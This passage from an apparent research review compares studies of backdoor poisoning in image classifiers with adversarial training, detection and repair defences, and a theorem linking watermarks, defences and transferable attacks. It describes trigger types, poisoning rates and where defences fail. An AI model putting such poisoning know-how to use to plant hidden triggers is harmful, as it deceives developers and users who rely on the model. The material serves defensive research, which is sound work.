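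The journal version of *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) adds tests with more triggers and larger amounts of poisoned data. Spatial training with small movements removed clean-label patches, but patches with false labels required larger movements, and the defence failed in some cases when 10% of the data was poisoned. Replacing a tenth of each adversarial perturbation with random noise raised clean accuracy by one or two points and hardly affected the protection.

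### Reconciling the experiments

Weng and colleagues found harm and Manoj and Blum found protection, even though both used the same dataset (MNIST), limit (0.3) and poisoning rate (5%). Their experiments differed in the labels and in the strength of the trigger, and Gao and colleagues' results help to separate the effects of the two. The table includes only training that limits the change to each pixel or colour value.

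| Labels of poisoned images | Trigger | Dataset | Backdoor after adversarial training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Faint "X" | MNIST | At most 6% success, down from 100% | Manoj and Blum |
| False | Faint overlay | CIFAR-10 | 4.6% success, down from 98.5% | Gao and colleagues |
| False | Visible patch | CIFAR-10 | Still effective | Gao and colleagues |
| Correct | Faint wave pattern | CIFAR-10 | About 0% success at a limit of 12/255 | Gao and colleagues |
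| Correct | Visible patch | MNIST | 67.2% success, up from 17.2% | Weng and colleagues |
| Correct | Visible patch | CIFAR-10 | 99.9% success, up from 64.1% | Weng and colleagues |

Adversarial training removed the faint triggers but not the visible patches, whether the labels were correct or false. The size of the trigger relative to the training limit therefore seems to matter more than the labels. The labels may explain why adversarial training raises the attack's success rate in some experiments and not in others. A patch with false labels usually works almost every time after ordinary training, so adversarial training can't make it much stronger, while a weak clean-label attack has room to improve.

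This is an inference, because none of these experiments varied trigger size and labels separately while holding everything else fixed. Manoj and Blum trained for only two passes through the data and used 40 steps of projected gradient descent, while Weng and colleagues used 10. The two groups also used different networks.

The account based on learned features is consistent with both outcomes. Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes the attacker may make. With a limit of 0.3, an attacker can add or erase the faint "X", so adversarial training teaches the model to ignore it. The attacker can't add or erase a bright patch within that limit, so the patch becomes more useful to the model when it can no longer rely on fragile features. On this account, the two attacks exploit the same learning process, but a defence against one protects against the other only when the trigger is among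 the changes the developer trained against.

The size of the trigger alone doesn't explain some results. The faint overlay could change a colour value by up to 25.5/255, far more than twice the limit of 4/255, yet adversarial training still removed most of its effect. The attack used in training may have added enough of the overlay to images from other classes to make it poor evidence for the target class. The success of training with a limit of 16/255 against a visible patch is harder to explain. The network may have learned less overall, as its low clean accuracy suggests.

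### Effects on other backdoor defences

A developer who uses adversarial training may also need to change how they look for backdoors. Weng and colleagues tested two methods that search the training data for images that produce unusual internal values in the network. In one test, they used an adversarially trained network and clean-label poison on CIFAR-10. When the poisoning rate was 5%, 50.1% of the images that one method removed contained the trigger. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, the figures were 10.6% and 5.2%. Poisoned images made up about 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class in these tests, so removing images from that class at random would have worked about as well.

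Neural Cleanse, by contrast, worked better on adversarially trained networks. To repair a model, the defender retrains it on images that carry the pattern Neural Cleanse has found, with many different labels. This reduced the success rate of a complicated watermark trigger from 99.7% to 39.3% on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and from 92.7% to 1.2% on an adversarially trained one. Weng and colleagues suggest combining Neural Cleanse with adversarial training as a quick way to resist both attacks. However, in all these comparisons the ordinary networks had poison with false labels and the adversarially trained ones had clean-label poison, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

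### Detecting triggers with tools for adversarial examples

Some defences leave the model unchanged and try to detect attacked inputs as they arrive. In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) took four methods designed for adversarial examples and applied them to triggered images. They used classifiers of digits, road signs and faces, and assumed that the defender could see the model's weights and internal values.

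The first method adds random noise to the weights and checks how often the answer changes. The second tracks which class the internal values resemble at each layer, since an attacked image tends to look like its true class in the early layers and like the wrong one later. The other two compare the image's internal values with those of normal images that received the same label, one by how densely those images surround it and the other by the distances to its nearest neighbours.

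The table gives averages over four backdoored models. Each score is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Adversarial examples | Triggered images | Lowest score for triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the weights | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Class at each layer | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
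| Density of similar images | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Distances to neighbours | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

On average, three of the four methods were better at detecting triggers than at detecting the adversarial examples they were designed for. Every method except the second scored lowest on a watermark spread over the whole face.

Jin and colleagues had to reverse the first method to make it work on triggers. An adversarial example lies close to the boundary between classes, so a little noise in the model's weights often changes the model's answer. Triggered images are more stable than clean ones. Noise strong enough to change the answer for most clean images generally left the answer for triggered images unchanged. The original test would therefore classify triggered images as especially trustworthy.

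Two other detectors failed on triggers for the same reason. One smooths an image or reduces its colour detail, then checks whether the model's confidence changes. The other takes the model's most common prediction across slightly noisy copies of the image. Both rely on these changes disrupting the attack, but the triggers still worked after them.

This difference in stability may partly reflect the choice of perturbation attack. Jin and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, so its examples tend to lie just across the decision boundary. Crawford and colleagues found that examples made with ordinary projected gradient descent usually kept their wrong label after flips, crops and rotations, so they might be harder to distinguish from triggered images.

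Good detection scores on both attacks do not prove that the attacks work in the same way, because a detector that looks for internal values unlike those of normal images would also flag other unusual inputs. Jin and colleagues chose separate settings for each dataset and did not test the detectors against attackers who knew about them.

### A defence built on the link between the attacks

Niu and colleagues based a repair method on their finding that a backdoored model's adversarial examples drift towards the target class. In its simple form, the defender has the backdoored model and a set of clean images about 5% as large as the training set, and proceeds as follows:

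1. Use the backdoored model to compute an untargeted adversarial example from each clean image.
2. Retrain the model briefly on these examples with the correct labels.
3. Retrain it briefly on the unaltered images to restore clean accuracy.

If the network represents the adversarial examples much as it represents triggered images, the second step works much like training the model on triggered images with their true labels, which weakens the association between the trigger and the target class. The table compares the method with brief retraining on clean images alone.

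| Dataset and trigger | Success before repair | After retraining on clean images | After retraining on adversarial examples | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 100.0% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 94.7%, 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10, warping | 99.5% | 12.8% | 0.5% | 94.2%, 94.3% |
| Road signs, patch | 100.0% | 8.3% | 0.5% | 99.0%, 94.4% |
| Road signs, warping | 98.8% | 4.2% | 0.5% | 99.0%, 96.6% |
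| Ten ImageNet classes, patch | 99.2% | 95.8% | 1.7% | 97.4%, 92.8% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, warping | 86.1% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 97.4%, 95.1% |

On the small images, retraining on clean pictures already removed most of the backdoor. The clearest evidence that adversarial examples help comes from the patch on ImageNet, where retraining on clean pictures had almost no effect. The accuracy columns refer to the repair with adversarial examples, which lowered clean accuracy by two to five points on the datasets other than CIFAR-10.

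These results are compatible with those of Weng and colleagues, who trained their networks on poisoned data throughout. Niu and colleagues retrained on clean images, so nothing in the new data linked the trigger to the target class.

The full method, Progressive Unified Defense, is for a defender whose extra images may also be poisoned. It repeats the repair several times and averages the successive versions of the model. It also compares the repaired model's predictions with the original's, because they tend to differ on images that contain the trigger. A separate filter helps find the remaining poisoned images, and the method then trains the model to unlearn them. It found at least 499 of the 500 poisoned images in each of three tests. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rates of five backdoors from about 99% or more to between 0.3% and 1.4%.

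Niu and colleagues' explanation of why the method works is less certain. Karayalçin and colleagues later found that the drift nearly disappeared for several triggers on a dataset with 100 classes. A useful control would be to retrain the backdoored model on adversarial examples computed from a clean model. If those removed the backdoor equally well, the method would not depend on any special resemblance between the backdoored model's adversarial examples and the trigger.

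Niu and colleagues also report that their full method is competitive with leading defences against perturbations. They attribute this to continued training on adversarial examples after removing the backdoor. Removing a backdoor can't be expected to provide this protection by itself, because at best it restores a clean model, which an attacker can still fool with perturbations.

### A theorem on watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

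Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, study the relationship mathematically. They consider watermarks, which are backdoors that owners plant in their own models to recognise stolen copies. The owner keeps a set of secret queries that look like ordinary inputs. Someone who relies on the stolen model will get too many of them wrong, but someone with enough resources can independently train a model that answers them well.

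Their theorem applies to any classification task that a model can learn with a low error rate. For each task, at least one of the following exists:

- a watermark that a thief with much less computing power than the owner cannot remove
- a defence that either answers an attacker's queries mostly correctly or recognises that they are an attack
- a transferable attack, meaning queries that look ordinary but fool every model that a defender with similar resources could train

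The proof treats the problem as a game between an owner and a thief. To get past a watermark, the thief must answer the secret queries correctly or notice that they are a test. If a procedure does this reliably, a developer could use it on an attacker's queries as a defence. If there is no such procedure, some ordinary-looking queries defeat every thief. Those queries form a watermark if a party with more computing power can answer them, and a transferable attack if nobody with comparable resources can.

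The theorem also implies that if an attacker can run $T$ steps of computation, a defender needs roughly $T^2$ steps to be sure of finding a defence where one exists. Against an attacker with a million steps, the defender needs about a trillion.

Głuch and colleagues construct a task that has a transferable attack, using a form of encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it. They also prove that any task with a transferable attack must be hard in a sense related to cryptography.

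The theorem guarantees at least one of the three, but a task can have more than one, so it does not establish that resisting perturbations makes a model easier to backdoor. Tasks with a bounded VC dimension always have a defence, and Głuch and colleagues give an example that also has a watermark against thieves with little computing power. The theorem also covers different attacks from those in the experiments. Its attack queries need not be small changes to real images, but they must be hard to distinguish from ordinary inputs, which rules out a yellow square on a stop sign.

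### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experiment combining the designs of Weng and colleagues and of Manoj and Blum could settle the disagreement over adversarial training. It would use one network, one trigger shape and a fixed number of poisoned images. Researchers would set the trigger's brightness to half, one, two and four times the training limit, test each level with correct and with false labels, and then repeat all the tests with a different limit.

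If the outcome depends on the trigger's size relative to the perturbation limit, adversarial training should remove faint triggers and leave bright ones, whether the poisoned examples have correct or false labels. Changing the limit should also change how bright a trigger must be to survive. If the outcome depends on the labels instead, adversarial training should make a faint trigger more effective when the labels are correct and remove the same trigger when they are false.

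The experiment would also need networks trained with random noise strong enough to lower clean accuracy by the same amount. If these networks became equally vulnerable to bright triggers, robustness to perturbations would not be the cause. The result with noise-filtering layers is already weak evidence for this. Measuring robust accuracy in every run would show whether any kind of training protects against both attacks.
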